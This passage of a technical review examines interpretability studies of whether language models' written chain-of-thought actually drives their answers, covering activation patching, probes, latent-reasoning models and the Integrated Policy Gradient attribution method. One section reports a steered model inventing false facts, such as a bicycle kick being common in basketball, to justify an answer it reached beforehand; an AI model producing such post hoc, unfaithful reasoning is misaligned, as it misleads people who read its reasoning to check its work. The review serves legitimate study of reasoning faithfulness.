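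Attention can explain some of the low scores. By layer 20, it may already have moved the needed information from the reasoning tokens to later tokens, and patching the reasoning tokens at that layer does not undo this. Sathyanarayanan and colleagues therefore interpret a low index to mean that those positions have no further effect from that layer onward. Attention does not easily explain Qwen3-4B's score of zero at every layer, because patching an early layer should cut off most of what the reasoning contributes. But the index is also zero whenever the random patches do at least as much damage as the patches being tested.

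### Moving a state from the trace into a direct answer

Mehrafarin, Parekh and Konstas (2026) tested the other direction in *When Chain-of-Thought Fails, the Solution Hides in the Hidden States*. They had two models solve GSM8K problems with written reasoning, then gave each model the same problems with an instruction to answer without showing steps. They copied the residual stream at one token of the reasoning trace into the same layer at the last token of the direct-answer prompt, and let the model continue. Every patch goes to that last token, so the two runs can differ in length.

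| Model | Direct answer | Written reasoning | At least one patch gives the correct answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 8.7% | 84.6% | 99.5% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 19.8% | 89.2% | 99.7% |

The last column is less impressive than it looks because the researchers typically tried more than 2,000 patches per problem and needed only one to work. Individual patches succeeded about 20% to 35% of the time, depending on the layer. The content of the activation still mattered. When the researchers replaced successful patches with random vectors of the same length, only 20.7% of the replacements produced the correct answer.

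Successful patches often worked by making the model write out its reasoning again. In Llama, patches that led to a full written solution were correct 62.5% of the time, compared with 10.8% for those that led to a bare answer. Patches from the first quarter of the trace succeeded more often (33.6%) than those from the last quarter (22.0%), and patches from verbs succeeded more often than those from numbers used in calculations. When the model had enough room to write, the best single combination of layer and early position worked for 80% of the problems. An activation from early in the trace, before the model has done most of the arithmetic, may therefore mainly carry a plan or a tendency to work through the problem. Mehrafarin and colleagues show that such a state is often sufficient to start a correct solution, but not that it contains the solution.

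Patches sometimes succeeded even when the original trace ended in a wrong answer, but less often; the median share of successful patches in these cases was 8%. The model may have had useful information partway through the trace and then made a mistake, but a second attempt at the problem could also have just avoided the mistake.

The November 2026 follow-up, *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers*, extended the method to 25 tasks. For each question, the researchers averaged the trace states whose patches succeeded ($c^+$) and those whose patches failed ($c^-$), and computed the direction

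$$d \propto c^+ - 0.5\,c^-.$$

They then rotated the last activation of the direct prompt to point along $d$, just once and before the model wrote anything. Average accuracy rose from 46% to 85% in Llama and from 52% to 86% in Qwen, above the 69% and 77% reached with written reasoning. The models wrote 19 tokens on average, about a tenth as many as with a full trace.

However, the researchers used the correct answer to sort the states from which they built $d$. On a true-or-false question, the average of the successful states could simply encode "true" or "false". Consistent with this explanation, Llama's accuracy at evaluating logical expressions was 100% with $d$ and 7% with the failed average. The explanation is less plausible for GSM8K, where the answers are open-ended numbers. On that task, $d$ raised Llama's accuracy from 9% to 86%, and the model wrote short calculations averaging 39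 tokens. Neither a direction averaged over all the questions in a task nor a model trained to predict $d$ from the direct prompt gave an overall improvement. The experiment therefore shows that a suitable starting state exists for most questions, but not that the model could reach it without the trace.

### Features and attention heads

A whole residual stream carries many kinds of information, so two studies transplanted smaller components. In *How Does Chain of Thought Think?*, Chen, Plaat and van Stein (2026) used sparse autoencoders on two Pythia models solving GSM8K problems. They moved a small set of features from a run with a reasoning prompt into a run without one. This significantly raised the log-probability of the answer in the 2.8-billion-parameter model but had no reliable effect in the 70-million-parameter one. Useful information was also spread widely beyond the top-ranked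 features. Two models are too few to establish a trend with size, and a higher log-probability does not mean the model would now answer correctly.

Dura, Öztürk and Tekir (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning via Sequential Activation Patching*, studied attention heads in Qwen2.5-0.5B. Their prompts led the model to write "The answer is" with and without reasoning, which gave the two runs a common reference point. They copied head outputs from the reasoning tokens into the run without reasoning, at the position just after this phrase. Copying the outputs of single heads had little effect. Copying those of sets of heads moved the model's predictions toward those of the reasoning run, and the shift was larger when the activations came from the same problem than from a different one. Random activations did not produce this shift.

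Switching off one set of selected attention heads reduced accuracy with written reasoning from 65.6% to zero. But the study used only 32 problems, so each problem changes accuracy by about three percentage points. Switching off randomly chosen heads also reduced accuracy, to 37.5%, and switching off heads selected for their response to random activations reduced it to 12.5% or 28.1%, depending on the metric. Much of the damage may therefore come from removing heads that the model needs for any coherent answer. Dura and colleagues acknowledge that the heads support functions such as formatting and keeping the example problem separate from the real one.

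### When does the model compute each result?

Patching between two traces with the same layout avoids the problem of aligning their tokens. *LLMs Faithfully and Iteratively Compute Answers During CoT* (Kudo, Aoki and colleagues, 2026) used problems such as "A = 1 + B, B = 2 + 3; A = ?". Three examples in the prompt led the model to write its steps in a fixed format, so the same kind of token always appeared at the same position.

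They first trained a separate linear probe for every position and layer to read the value of each variable. On two-step problems like this one, the best probe on Qwen2.5-7B before the reasoning began was right about B 50.5% of the time and about A 17.9% of the time. During the reasoning, accuracy rose to 100% for B and 97.4% for A. The probes usually became accurate a few tokens before the model wrote the value. The same order held in all nine models tested. When a problem included a variable that the answer did not depend on, no probe was right about its value more than 44% of the time.

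The researchers then patched activations from one problem into another, one equation and four layers at a time, while keeping the rest of the written text fixed. A patch succeeded if the next number became the correct one for the problem the activations came from. Patching the written reasoning changed the final answer, but patching the question had little effect. Each number depended mainly on the equation being written and on the most recent statement of the values it needed. For example, the 5 in "A = 1 + 5" depended on the earlier "B = 5".

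Kudo and colleagues conclude that the reasoning is faithful in this setting. Their design supports the narrower claim that, once the steps are written, the model computes the next number from them. Because the text is fixed, the design cannot detect any effect the question has by changing which steps the model writes. They explicitly leave such effects out of scope.

### Answers that exist before the reasoning

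Kudo and colleagues contrast their work with an earlier study of post hoc reasoning, in which a model reaches its answer before writing the steps. That study trained probes to predict Gemma-2 9B's final answer from its hidden state at the last token before the reasoning. On three of four yes-or-no tasks, including judging whether a sentence about sports is plausible, the probes scored above 0.9, where guessing scores 0.5. They did worse on logical deduction.

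A model might predict the answer early and still derive it again from the written steps. To test whether the early prediction affects the final answer, the study steered the model along the probe's direction, away from its original answer. Stronger steering changed more answers. Of the 69 responses GPT-4 classified at the strongest setting on the sports task, 34 stated true facts, but the new answer did not follow from them. Another 31 stated false facts that supported the new answer, such as that a bicycle kick is common in basketball.

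This shows that one direction can influence both the reasoning and the answer. It does not isolate the effect of the early prediction, because steering continued at every forward pass, including while the model wrote its conclusion. Strong steering also made some responses incoherent.

### Do these results conflict?

The experiments hold different things fixed, and so they measure different effects.

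| Experiment | What changes | What stays fixed | What a positive result shows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sathyanarayanan and colleagues | Activations at the reasoning tokens, in one layer | The question and the reasoning text | The answer still needs those positions from that layer onward |
| Mehrafarin and colleagues | The last activation of a direct prompt | The question and the instruction | One state from the trace is enough to lead to the answer |
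| Kudo and colleagues | Activations at one equation, in four layers | All the text before the next number | The model computes the next number from that equation |
| Post hoc steering | Activations throughout the run | The question | A direction that predicts the answer can also change it |

Most of these findings are compatible. A transplanted state can lead to a correct answer by making the model write new steps, which fits Kudo and colleagues' finding that models compute results as they write. The probing results differ mainly because the tasks differ. In the November study, written reasoning raised Llama's accuracy by only five points on sports questions but by 76 points on GSM8K. When a model can usually answer without written steps, a probe should be able to find the answer before the steps begin.

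The conflict between the low bypass-study scores and Kudo and colleagues' strong effects is harder to settle because the four experiments in the table used different combinations of model and task. The low scores also came from prompts that contained dataset facts or no reasoning. On current evidence, the arithmetic results are a better guide to calculations that a model cannot do in one pass, while the steering results are a reason for caution about easy yes-or-no questions.

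### Does the intervention change how the model reasons?

All these comparisons assume that the model keeps using its usual method after an intervention. In *Schrödinger's CoT*, a Brown University study, Kang, Musker and colleagues (2026) found evidence against this assumption. They gave GPT-OSS-20B, an open reasoning model from OpenAI, three-digit additions with 256 traces in a standard format. In a step such as "511 + 30 =", they changed 511 to 611 and checked whether the model wrote 641 or the original 541.

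On average, the model wrote the number implied by the change 39.3% of the time. Even when it only had to copy the final sum, it copied the changed number about half the time. When Kang and colleagues let the model continue freely, it explicitly corrected the error in 73.3% of the 60 traces they read. In another 23.3%, it reached the correct answer without mentioning the error, sometimes by adding a step that made the wrong number fit.

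The model may have worked out the sum without the trace, or it may normally use the trace but stop relying on a number that looks wrong. To test which, the researchers recorded attention patterns on 20 other addition problems and imposed them on runs with a changed number. The table shows the results for one addition step.

| Attention pattern | Output follows the changed number |
|---|---|
| Free to adjust | 21.1% |
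| Copied from runs with a changed number | 14.7% |
| Copied from unchanged runs | 73.3% |

The model followed the changed number far more often when given the attention pattern from an unchanged run. The middle row shows that imposing a pattern is not enough to cause this. Patching in layers 5 to 19 usually produced the changed result, but patching in earlier or later layers usually didn't. Kang and colleagues suggest that early layers detect the inconsistency and that attention then shifts away from the changed number.

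If so, inserted mistakes can understate a model's reliance on its trace for another reason besides poor fit with the context. Freezing the attention patterns does not show how much the model relies on the trace in an untouched run, because it forces attention heads to read the changed number even if the model could have obtained the sum elsewhere. The model may also be able to do this task without written steps, an alternative it might lack on harder problems.

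### Reasoning in continuous hidden states

Some experimental models produce latent thoughts instead of written steps, like the small model that Liang and Pan trained. In two such designs, Coconut and CODI, the model feeds its final hidden state back in as the next input instead of drawing a token. If $x$ is the question and $e_t$ is the input at latent step $t$, then

$$h_t = F(x, e_1, \ldots, e_t), \qquad e_{t+1} = g(h_t),$$

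where $F$ is the transformer, $h_t$ is the latent thought and $g$ either leaves it unchanged or applies a learned map. After a fixed number of steps, the model writes its answer. A reader has no trace to check, so researchers have looked for readable patterns in the hidden states.

*Observable Patterns Are Not Explanations* (Aswal, Ferraz and colleagues, June 2026) examined two patterns in models' hidden states. In Coconut, which replaces written steps with latent ones in stages during training, earlier researchers had found signs of a search through a graph. The readout from the hidden states first spread probability over several possible next nodes, then concentrated it on those leading to the target. In CODI, which learns by compressing written reasoning, the readout often matched intermediate results in arithmetic, as if the model were using its hidden states as a scratchpad.

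Aswal and colleagues trained versions of GPT-2 small with these methods, along with control models. One control went through Coconut's training stages but used learned placeholder tokens instead of feeding hidden states back, and it showed the same search pattern. Another kept the feedback but mixed up the training stages. Its search pattern was reversed, yet it still solved 96% of the graph problems. In arithmetic, the placeholder model's readouts matched intermediate results more often than CODI's did, although the placeholder model was much less accurate.

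The researchers then removed the latent steps when testing the models.

| Model | Graph problems, with and without latent steps | Arithmetic, with and without latent steps |
|---|---|---|
| Coconut | 98.0%, 97.8% | 35.7%, 7.7% |
| CODI | 80.0%, 80.0% | 41.8%, 25.6% |
| Placeholder tokens | 95.4%, 95.6% | 26.4%, 21.4% |
| Coconut with mixed stages | 96.0%, 91.8% | 30.8%, 39.1% |

Coconut's search pattern appeared on the task where removing the latent steps made almost no difference. Aswal and colleagues tested the latent steps by patching, which meant running the models on a different problem and restoring activations from the original one. On graph problems, the result was similar to that of removal, as restoring the latent steps recovered none of the original behaviour. On arithmetic, restoring all the latent steps together recovered more of the original behaviour than restoring any other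 position, in both Coconut versions and CODI.

The model with mixed stages did better at arithmetic without its latent steps, so the steps evidently affected its answers, but for the worse. This result doesn't fit a simple division into used and unused steps. Aswal and colleagues also amplified the directions to which the models' errors were most sensitive. On graph problems, strongly amplifying these directions changed the answers of Coconut and the placeholder model more often than amplifying random directions did. They conclude that the influence of latent steps is a matter of degree, although amplification by factors of up to 100 may reveal more about what the states can do under extreme conditions than about their normal role. The main experiments used a small model with six latent steps, trained separately for each task, so larger models that learn many tasks together might use their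 hidden states differently.

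## Can an outcome be traced to components across a whole reasoning trace?

Most of the experiments on hidden states measured the effect on the next number or on an answer soon afterward. A full reasoning trace is harder to study because a single grade at the end is the only evidence about components that were active at thousands of tokens. Researchers can change a component and count how many complete solutions are correct. They can also estimate that count with a gradient from reinforcement learning.

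### The cost of testing by rollouts

Suppose that amplifying a component raises a model's accuracy from 63% to 66%. To have an 80% chance of detecting this at the usual 5% significance level, a researcher needs

$$n \approx \frac{(1.96 + 0.84)^2\,(0.63 \times 0.37 + 0.66 \times 0.34)}{0.03^2} \approx 4{,}000$$

independent rollouts with the component amplified, and as many without. Using the same problems in both conditions would reduce the number somewhat.

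Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B-Instruct, a small mathematics model, writes about 550 tokens per solution on MATH-500, so testing one component would take 2.2 million forward passes. The residual stream has 1,536 coordinates at each layer, so testing every coordinate in one layer would take 3.4 billion. A reasoning model of the same size, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, writes about 4,000 tokens per solution, which raises the total to about 25 billion. Single coordinates probably have effects much smaller than three points, and detecting an effect a tenth as large takes a hundred times as many rollouts.

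### A gradient for a yes-or-no outcome

The correctness of one sampled solution does not change smoothly with an activation, but the probability of a correct solution does. Let $\pi(\tau; h)$ be the probability that the model writes the trace $\tau$ when a component has activation $h$, and let $R(\tau)$ be 1 if the answer is correct and 0 if not. The expected accuracy is

$$J(h) = \sum_\tau \pi(\tau; h)\, R(\tau).$$

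A small change in $h$ slightly changes the probability of each trace, so $J$ has a useful gradient even though $R$ does not. The derivative of $\pi$ equals $\pi$ times the derivative of $\log \pi$, which gives

$$\frac{\partial J}{\partial h} = \sum_\tau \pi(\tau; h)\, \frac{\partial \log \pi(\tau; h)}{\partial h}\, R(\tau) = \mathbb{E}_\tau\!\left[\frac{\partial \log \pi(\tau; h)}{\partial h}\, R(\tau)\right].$$

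The right-hand side is an average over traces the model generates, so a researcher can estimate it from a sample of rollouts. The log probability of a trace is the sum of its tokens' log probabilities, each of which has an ordinary gradient. This formula is the policy gradient, which is used in reinforcement learning to adjust a model's parameters. Li and colleagues apply it to activations instead, to explain a model that stays fixed.

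Suppose a model solves the pens problem exactly when its first step is to multiply, and that it multiplies with probability $p = 1/(1 + e^{-h})$. When $p$ is 0.6, accuracy rises with $h$ at a rate of $p(1-p) = 0.24$. The formula gives the same rate from rollouts. In 60% of them, the model multiplies first and receives a reward of 1, and the log probability of that step rises with $h$ at a rate of $1 - p = 0.4$. The other 40% get a reward of 0, so the average of reward times rate is 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24.

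In this version, wrong traces contribute nothing to the estimate. If we subtract the average reward of 0.6 from every reward, a correct trace contributes 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.16 and a wrong one contributes (−0.6) × (−0.6) = 0.36. The average is still 0.24, but the contributions vary half as much from one trace to the next.

A reward measured against such a baseline is called an advantage. Li and colleagues compute it with GRPO, which samples a group of rollouts on the same problem, subtracts the group's mean reward from each reward and divides by the group's standard deviation. Rewards of 1, 1, 0 and 0 have a mean of 0.5 and a standard deviation of 0.5, so they become +1, +1, −1 and −1. If all the rollouts succeed or all fail, every reward equals the mean and the group provides no information.

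Every token in a trace receives the same advantage, so if a trace contains a false start but ends correctly, the false start counts in favour of the components that produced it. Only averaging over many rollouts can correct this, and the listed settings use groups of just three or five.

### Integrated Policy Gradient

Integrated Policy Gradient (IPG), which Li and colleagues introduced in February 2026, combines this gradient with integrated gradients. The score of component $i$ on one problem is

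$$\mathrm{IPG}_i = \sum_t \Delta_{t,i} \int_0^1 g_{t,i}(\alpha)\, d\alpha, \qquad g_{t,i}(\alpha) = \mathbb{E}\!\left[A\, \frac{\partial \log \pi(a_t \mid s_t;\, h'_t + \alpha \Delta_t)}{\partial h_{t,i}}\right].$$

Here $a_t$ is the token chosen at step $t$, $s_t$ is the question plus the text so far, and $A$ is the advantage. The difference $\Delta_t = h_t - h'_t$ is the layer's normal activation minus a baseline $h'_t$, which is zero in the main experiments. The policy gradient $g_{t,i}(\alpha)$ is taken with the activation a fraction $\alpha$ of the way from the baseline to its normal value. The calculation proceeds as follows:

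1. Sample several solutions to a problem, score them and convert the scores to advantages.
2. At each token, scale the layer's activations from near zero up to their normal values in ten steps, and average the gradient of the token's log probability.
3. Multiply by the advantage and by the activation, then add up the results over all tokens.
4. Average over a set of problems and select the components with the highest scores.

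To test the selected components, the researchers multiply their activations by a factor $\gamma$ at every token while the model generates text. A factor of 1.1, for example, amplifies them by 10%. The components are either SAE features or single coordinates of the residual stream, which the researchers call neurons. Scoring the Qwen model took two hours on one GPU.

As written, the formula counts an activation's effect only on the token chosen at the same position. If an activation makes the model write "multiply" instead of "add", the formula credits it for the consequences, because the advantage comes from the end of the trace. But an activation can also affect later tokens directly through attention, and the formula omits that effect. In the pens problem, the model might write "10" by attending to component P's activation at the position of the written "12", and the formula does not credit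 that activation for the "10".

In the derivation, the scores add up to the difference in expected reward between normal activations and all-zero ones. This holds only with new rollouts at each of the ten steps, because a model with weakened activations would write different text. The scoring formula appears to average over the unmodified model's rollouts instead, and GRPO's division by the standard deviation changes the scale. The scores are therefore better suited to ranking components than to measuring the size of their effects.

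### Removing the selected components

Li and colleagues set the highest-ranked SAE features to zero while the Qwen model worked on MATH-500 problems. Accuracy fell from 63.0% to 28.8%, whereas zeroing random features lowered it to 59.8%. On AlpacaEval, which tests general instruction following, zeroing the highest-ranked features lowered the score from 12.1 to 10.8, and zeroing random ones lowered it to 9.8.

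With the features removed, the model lost 171 of its 315 correct answers on MATH-500, far too many to be chance. This is the best evidence that the method finds features the model needs for mathematics. The AlpacaEval result suggests that removing them does not damage the model's writing in general, although the model's score there was already too low to fall far. AlpacaEval is also a poor control for skills specific to mathematical solutions, so a feature that the model needs to write equations, or to present its answer in the form the grader expects, could produce the same pattern.

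### Amplifying them

The table shows percentage accuracy after the researchers amplified components chosen by different methods. The model always picked the most probable token. The researchers searched for the best settings for each rival method.

| Components amplified | Qwen: GSM8K | MATH-500 | AIME | GPQA | Llama 3.1 8B: GSM8K | MATH-500 | AIME | GPQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 82.4 | 63.0 | 10.0 | 24.8 | 85.9 | 41.8 | 6.7 | 23.2 |
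| Random | 82.9 | 63.2 | 16.7 | 26.8 | 86.2 | 41.4 | 6.7 | 27.8 |
| Most active | 82.6 | 63.4 | 20.0 | 25.8 | 85.8 | 43.0 | 13.3 | 25.3 |
| Active on reasoning-related words | 82.3 | 62.2 | 13.3 | 24.2 | 86.1 | 40.8 | 6.7 | 21.2 |
| Control vector from contrasting prompts | 83.9 | 62.6 | 16.7 | 28.8 | 86.0 | 40.0 | 6.7 | 28.8 |
| SAE features with high ReasonScore | 83.3 | 64.0 | 13.3 | 25.8 | 86.3 | 41.8 | 10.0 | 26.8 |
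| IPG, residual-stream coordinates | 84.6 | 65.8 | 20.0 | 33.3 | 87.2 | 42.4 | 13.3 | 27.3 |
| IPG, SAE features | 84.8 | 66.0 | 20.0 | 35.4 | 87.4 | 44.0 | 20.0 | 29.8 |

IPG with SAE features has the best or tied-best result in every column. The gains are mostly small. On Qwen, they amount to about 31 more correct answers out of 1,319 on GSM8K, 15 out of 500 on MATH-500 and 3 out of 30 on AIME. Amplifying the most active coordinates gives the same gain on AIME without any gradient or outcome signal. On Llama, random components did slightly better on GPQA than the coordinates IPG selected.

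The published error margins make these differences look more certain than they are. The margins are about one percentage point or less on MATH-500 and three to five points on AIME. If they accounted for the limited number of problems, they would be about four points on MATH-500 and 11 to 14 on AIME. A model with a 10% chance of solving each of 30 problems would solve at least six in about one of every 14 attempts.

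Hochlehnert, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2025) also found AIME scores to be unstable. In *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning*, they report that accuracy on AIME 2024 varied by up to 15 percentage points between random seeds, and they recommend averaging at least ten runs. Always choosing the most probable token removes this randomness but not the instability, because a slight change to the activations can alter one early token and change the rest of the solution. This may be why even random amplification solved two more AIME problems on Qwen.

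Li and colleagues' method also improved results with random sampling. The share of problems with at least one correct solution in eight attempts rose from 25.1% to 32.6% on AIME and from 76.4% to 77.8% on MATH-500. With amplification, the larger model Qwen3-14B solved 12 more problems on MATH-500 and two more on AIME.

Both unmodified models scored no better than guessing on GPQA, so the gains may not reflect better scientific reasoning. If Qwen sometimes failed to give a readable answer, an intervention could raise its score from 25% to 35% just by making it finish its responses properly.

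It is also unclear which outcome the method traced. The main experiments could score solutions by correctness or with a reward model, a separate network that rates their quality. Scoring by correctness raised Qwen's accuracy to 64.2% on MATH-500 and 26.8% on GPQA, while scoring with the reward model raised it to 65.8% and 35.4%. Li and colleagues suggest that the reward model provides richer information about the reasoning. It might also give higher scores to certain writing styles, in which case some of the selected components would matter for style.

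### Comparison with direct intervention

If IPG approximates causal mediation analysis, it should select the components that most affect the outcome when intervened on directly. To check this without testing each coordinate separately, Li and colleagues set random groups of coordinates to zero while the model solved a subset of MATH-500. They took the coordinates in the groups whose zeroing did the most damage as a reference set, then measured how many of each method's top 5% of coordinates were in it.

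| Method | Overlap, Qwen | Overlap, DeepSeek distilled model |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.064 | 0.064 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.091 | 0.066 |
| Neuron Shapley | 0.072 | 0.065 |
| AttnLRP | 0.082 | 0.062 |
| Integrated Policy Gradient | 0.305 | 0.246 |

Neuron Shapley estimates a component's average contribution across many combinations of components. IPG agrees with the reference set far better than the other methods, including on the longer traces of the distilled model. But about 70% of the coordinates IPG selected for Qwen were not in the set. The set is also uncertain, because a coordinate can be included just because it is in the same group as a more important one.

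The reference set and the scores both compare normal activations with zero, a value that may not occur in ordinary use. Their agreement is therefore evidence that IPG predicts the results of zero ablation, but it doesn't show whether using resampled activations instead of zero would give a similar ranking.

The other three attribution methods barely beat random selection in this test, yet amplifying the coordinates they selected still raised Qwen's accuracy on all four benchmarks. On MATH-500, accuracy reached 64.0% to 64.8% with these methods, compared with 65.8% with IPG. Amplification can evidently raise accuracy without targeting the components that matter most under ablation. The amplification results therefore support IPG's choice of components less strongly than the ablation and overlap results do.

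The evidence for integrating the gradient is also limited. For residual-stream coordinates, the plain policy gradient at the normal activations gave 64.6% on MATH-500 and 16.7% on AIME. Integration added six correct answers on MATH-500 and one on AIME.

### Selecting by outcome without a gradient

Researchers can use outcomes without estimating causal effects. In *Identifying and Transferring Reasoning-Critical Neurons*, Dong, Yan and colleagues (2026) sampled correct and incorrect solutions to the same problems and compared each feed-forward neuron's average activation in the two groups. They kept neurons whose average was positive in one group and negative in the other, ranked them by the size of the difference, and steered the model toward the pattern in correct solutions. They steered only when a separate classifier predicted that the model would fail.

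Qwen3-1.7B improved on all ten mathematics and coding benchmarks. The largest gains were again on the smallest tests. Accuracy on the AIME 2024 problems rose from 47.8% to 60.9% (from 11 to 14 correct answers out of 23), while accuracy on MATH-500 rose by 1.6 points.

Comparing a neuron's activity in correct and incorrect solutions does not show whether it affected the outcome. A neuron could be more active in failed solutions because it contributed to the mistake, or because it responds to the confused text that follows one. *CorrSteer* (2025) addresses this by ranking SAE features by their correlation with success, then discarding those that don't improve results when used for steering. IPG should be less prone to this confusion, because a neuron that only responds to a mistake has no effect on the next token and gets a score of zero. The studies use different models and components, so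 we cannot tell from them whether this advantage leads to better selections.

### Transfer to other tasks and models

Components that carry out general reasoning should matter on more than one dataset. Li and colleagues compared the coordinates selected on different benchmarks and found overlaps ranging from 0.50 (GSM8K and GPQA) to 0.69 (GSM8K and MATH-500). Random selections overlapped by 0.08 to 0.14.

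Amplifying coordinates chosen on MATH-500 raised accuracy on GSM8K from 82.4% to 84.1%, and on HumanEval, a programming test, from 11.6% to 21.3%, compared with 15.2% for the best of the other methods. Coordinates chosen on HumanEval raised accuracy on a commonsense test from 21.1% to 22.7%. The programming gain is the largest, but it may partly reflect better formatting, since a mathematics model that solves so few programming problems may often fail to produce code in the required form. The overlap between datasets is also ambiguous, because worked answers to all of these questions share some vocabulary and layout.

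The researchers also amplified coordinates from the Qwen model in DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, which was developed from the same base model. Accuracy rose from 60.6% to 63.8% on MATH-500, from 16.7% to 30.0% on AIME 2024 and from 13.3% to 30.0% on AIME 2025. They conclude that distillation may preserve and strengthen the base model's reasoning mechanisms.

The unmodified model's scores in the transfer experiment were unusually low. Li, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Reason Efficiently with Interventional Step Credit*, measured the same model at 81.7% on MATH-500 and 27.6% on AIME 2024, allowing up to 16,384 tokens and averaging repeated random samples. That MATH-500 score is 18 points higher than the amplified model's score in the transfer experiment. If the unmodified model was getting stuck in repetition or running out of tokens in that experiment, amplification might have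 helped it finish without improving its reasoning.

Memorisation is another concern for benchmarks older than the models. *One Symptom, Three Levers* (2026), a review of a training method for reasoning models, reports that some models can complete half of the AIME 2024 problem statements from memory. A component could then raise accuracy by helping the model recall a solution. Recall is unlikely to explain the AIME 2025 gain, because both models came out before that exam.

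### Reasoning, or something that reasoning needs?

IPG chooses SAE features by their estimated effect on the outcome, but Li and colleagues describe those features based on the text that activates them most strongly. Feature 7349 responds to calculations such as "0.25 * 80", feature 486 to "first step", and feature 12179 to "Therefore" at the start of a conclusion. Li and colleagues associate these features with calculation, planning and summarising, respectively.

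These descriptions rest on the same kind of co-occurrence that the paper criticises. Ma and colleagues found that inserting a few words was enough to activate many supposed reasoning features, and the same could be true of feature 12179. The ablation result would still hold, but it does not support the label, because a feature can be essential to correct answers and still be mislabelled. For example, a feature that makes the model write "Therefore, the answer is" could raise the model's score simply because a grader cannot mark a solution with no answer.

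Outcome signals can favour such simple effects. In *Small Vectors, Big Effects*, Sinii, Balagansky and colleagues (2025) trained a vector that was added to one layer's activations at every token, using the policy gradient with correctness as the reward. Training starts from a zero vector, so its first step follows essentially the same gradient as IPG without integration, summed over tokens. In Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a vector at the last layer closed more than half the accuracy gap between the original model and a fully trained one.

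This vector mainly made the model more likely to begin its solution with "To". Adding "To" to the end of each prompt, with the model unchanged, raised accuracy by 10 to 11 percentage points, about three-quarters of the vector's gain. In Llama 3.1 8B, the last-layer vector had a smaller effect and favoured "Step". An opening word contains none of the calculation, but it can lead the model to write a worked solution. A high score from an attribution method based on correctness would therefore be accurate, but it would be a mistake to interpret the word as a reasoning mechanism.

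Vectors at other layers worked differently. The vector one layer earlier also promoted words for procedures, such as "calculations" instead of "solution", and symbols that begin a new line or a code comment. Li and colleagues intervened in the middle-to-late layers, not the last one, so their components may do more than select an opening word.

*Surrogate Signals from Format and Length* (Xin, Liu and colleagues, 2025) replaced the correctness reward. One replacement checked only whether the answer was in a valid mathematical format, and another also favoured solutions of moderate length. The table shows average accuracy on three mathematics benchmarks after training.

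| Reward | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Llama-based 8B model |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 36.6% | 18.7% |
| Correct answer | 53.0% | 38.7% |
| Valid format | 51.6% | 30.4% |
| Valid format and moderate length | 56.8% | 35.7% |

On Qwen, the rewards that ignored correctness did about as well as the one that checked it. Format accounted for roughly 85% of the improvement in the first 15 training steps. The correctness reward had a clearer advantage on the Llama-based model. Xin and colleagues argue that training mostly brings out abilities the model already has.

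Their models had more to learn about format than Li and colleagues' instruction-trained models, so format probably explains less of the IPG results. Length does not fully explain them either. When the Qwen model's accuracy on GSM8K rose by 1.7 points in the transfer test, its average solution shrank only from 320 tokens to 316.

Length is a more plausible explanation of the accuracy results for the distilled model. Li and colleagues ran IPG on it with a reward for length, and amplifying the top 1% of coordinates steadily shortened its traces without reducing accuracy. When they instead rewarded words such as "wait" and "double check", amplification raised the number of these words from 114 to 157 per AIME problem and produced one more correct answer out of 30. IPG can therefore find components that affect several properties of a trace. To test which property explains the accuracy results,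 researchers could compare the components selected by correctness with those selected by format or length. They could also limit the analysis to correct and incorrect solutions with the same layout and similar length, so that format could not affect the advantage.

### Crediting a step instead of a component

IPG adds up each component's score over the whole trace, so the final ranking does not show at which step a component mattered. Interventional Step Credit, which Li, Bai and colleagues introduced in October 2026, assigns a value to each written step but does not identify the components behind it.

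The method changes the model's parameters instead of the text or a single activation. Let $x_n$ be the question and all the text before step $s_n$. The original model first answers immediately after $x_n$, which gives an answer $a_n$. The researchers then train a copy of the model to make $s_n$ less likely after $x_n$, using the loss

$$-\frac{2}{\beta} \log \sigma\!\left(\beta \log \frac{\pi_0(s_n \mid x_n)}{\pi(s_n \mid x_n)}\right),$$

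where $\pi_0$ is the original model, $\pi$ is the copy, $\sigma$ is the logistic function and $\beta$ is 0.1. The loss falls as the copy becomes less likely to write the step. A second term discourages changes to the copy's predictions on other traces. This process is called unlearning, and takes five updates per step. The credit is the change in confidence:

$$c_n = \left|\,\ell_0(a_n \mid x_n) - \ell_{-n}(a_n \mid x_n)\,\right|,$$

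where $\ell_0$ and $\ell_{-n}$ are the average log probabilities of the answer's tokens before and after unlearning.

Suppose the next step in the pens problem is "3 × 4 = 12". When the original model is made to answer before writing that step, it gives "10" a log probability of −0.2. If unlearning the step lowers this to −1.1, the credit is 0.9. If the model reaches 10 without relying on this calculation, the credit should be close to zero.

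This method avoids a problem with resampling, which gives little importance to predictable calculations because the model soon writes them again. Here the text stays fixed and the model writes no further reasoning, so it can't restore the step. But the model has to give the answer $a_n$ early. On a hard problem, $a_n$ may be a guess, and the credit then measures how much that guess depends on the step. Because the formula takes the absolute value, a step also gets high credit if unlearning it makes the model more confident.

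Li, Bai and colleagues tested the scores on 50 correct traces from a 7-billion-parameter distilled model. They deleted the lowest-scoring steps and asked for an answer based on the rest. Accuracy generally stayed higher than when they chose which steps to delete by attention or by the uncertainty of the model's predictions, especially when they deleted a large share of the trace. In another test, unlearning high-credit steps changed the model's answers much more often than unlearning low-credit ones.

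Accuracy on 25 unrelated problems was similar whether or not the unlearned step had high credit. This makes it unlikely that unlearning high-credit steps simply does more general damage to the model, but narrower side effects are still possible. Training a model not to write "3 × 4 = 12" could weaken its multiplication in general, or its tendency to write "12" in any context. The researchers acknowledge that the scores depend on how selective the unlearning is.

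Calculating the credit for every step during training would take too much compute, so the researchers scored 1,000 traces for each model, labelled the top 40% of steps as important and trained another model to predict the labels. They used its predictions to train reasoning models to skip unimportant steps. Average accuracy on six mathematics benchmarks rose from 54.5% to 62.9% for the 1.5-billion-parameter model, with traces 57% shorter, and from 69.4% to 73.9% for the 7-billion-parameter model, with traces 62% shorter.

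Most of the accuracy gain does not depend on step credit. A method that rewards short correct solutions without judging individual steps reached 62.2% and 73.7%, but its traces were 22% and 70% longer. Replacing unlearning with a simpler perturbation of the steps also gave similar accuracy and longer traces. The step scores therefore seem useful mainly for identifying text the model can leave out.

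## When do interventions give misleading answers?

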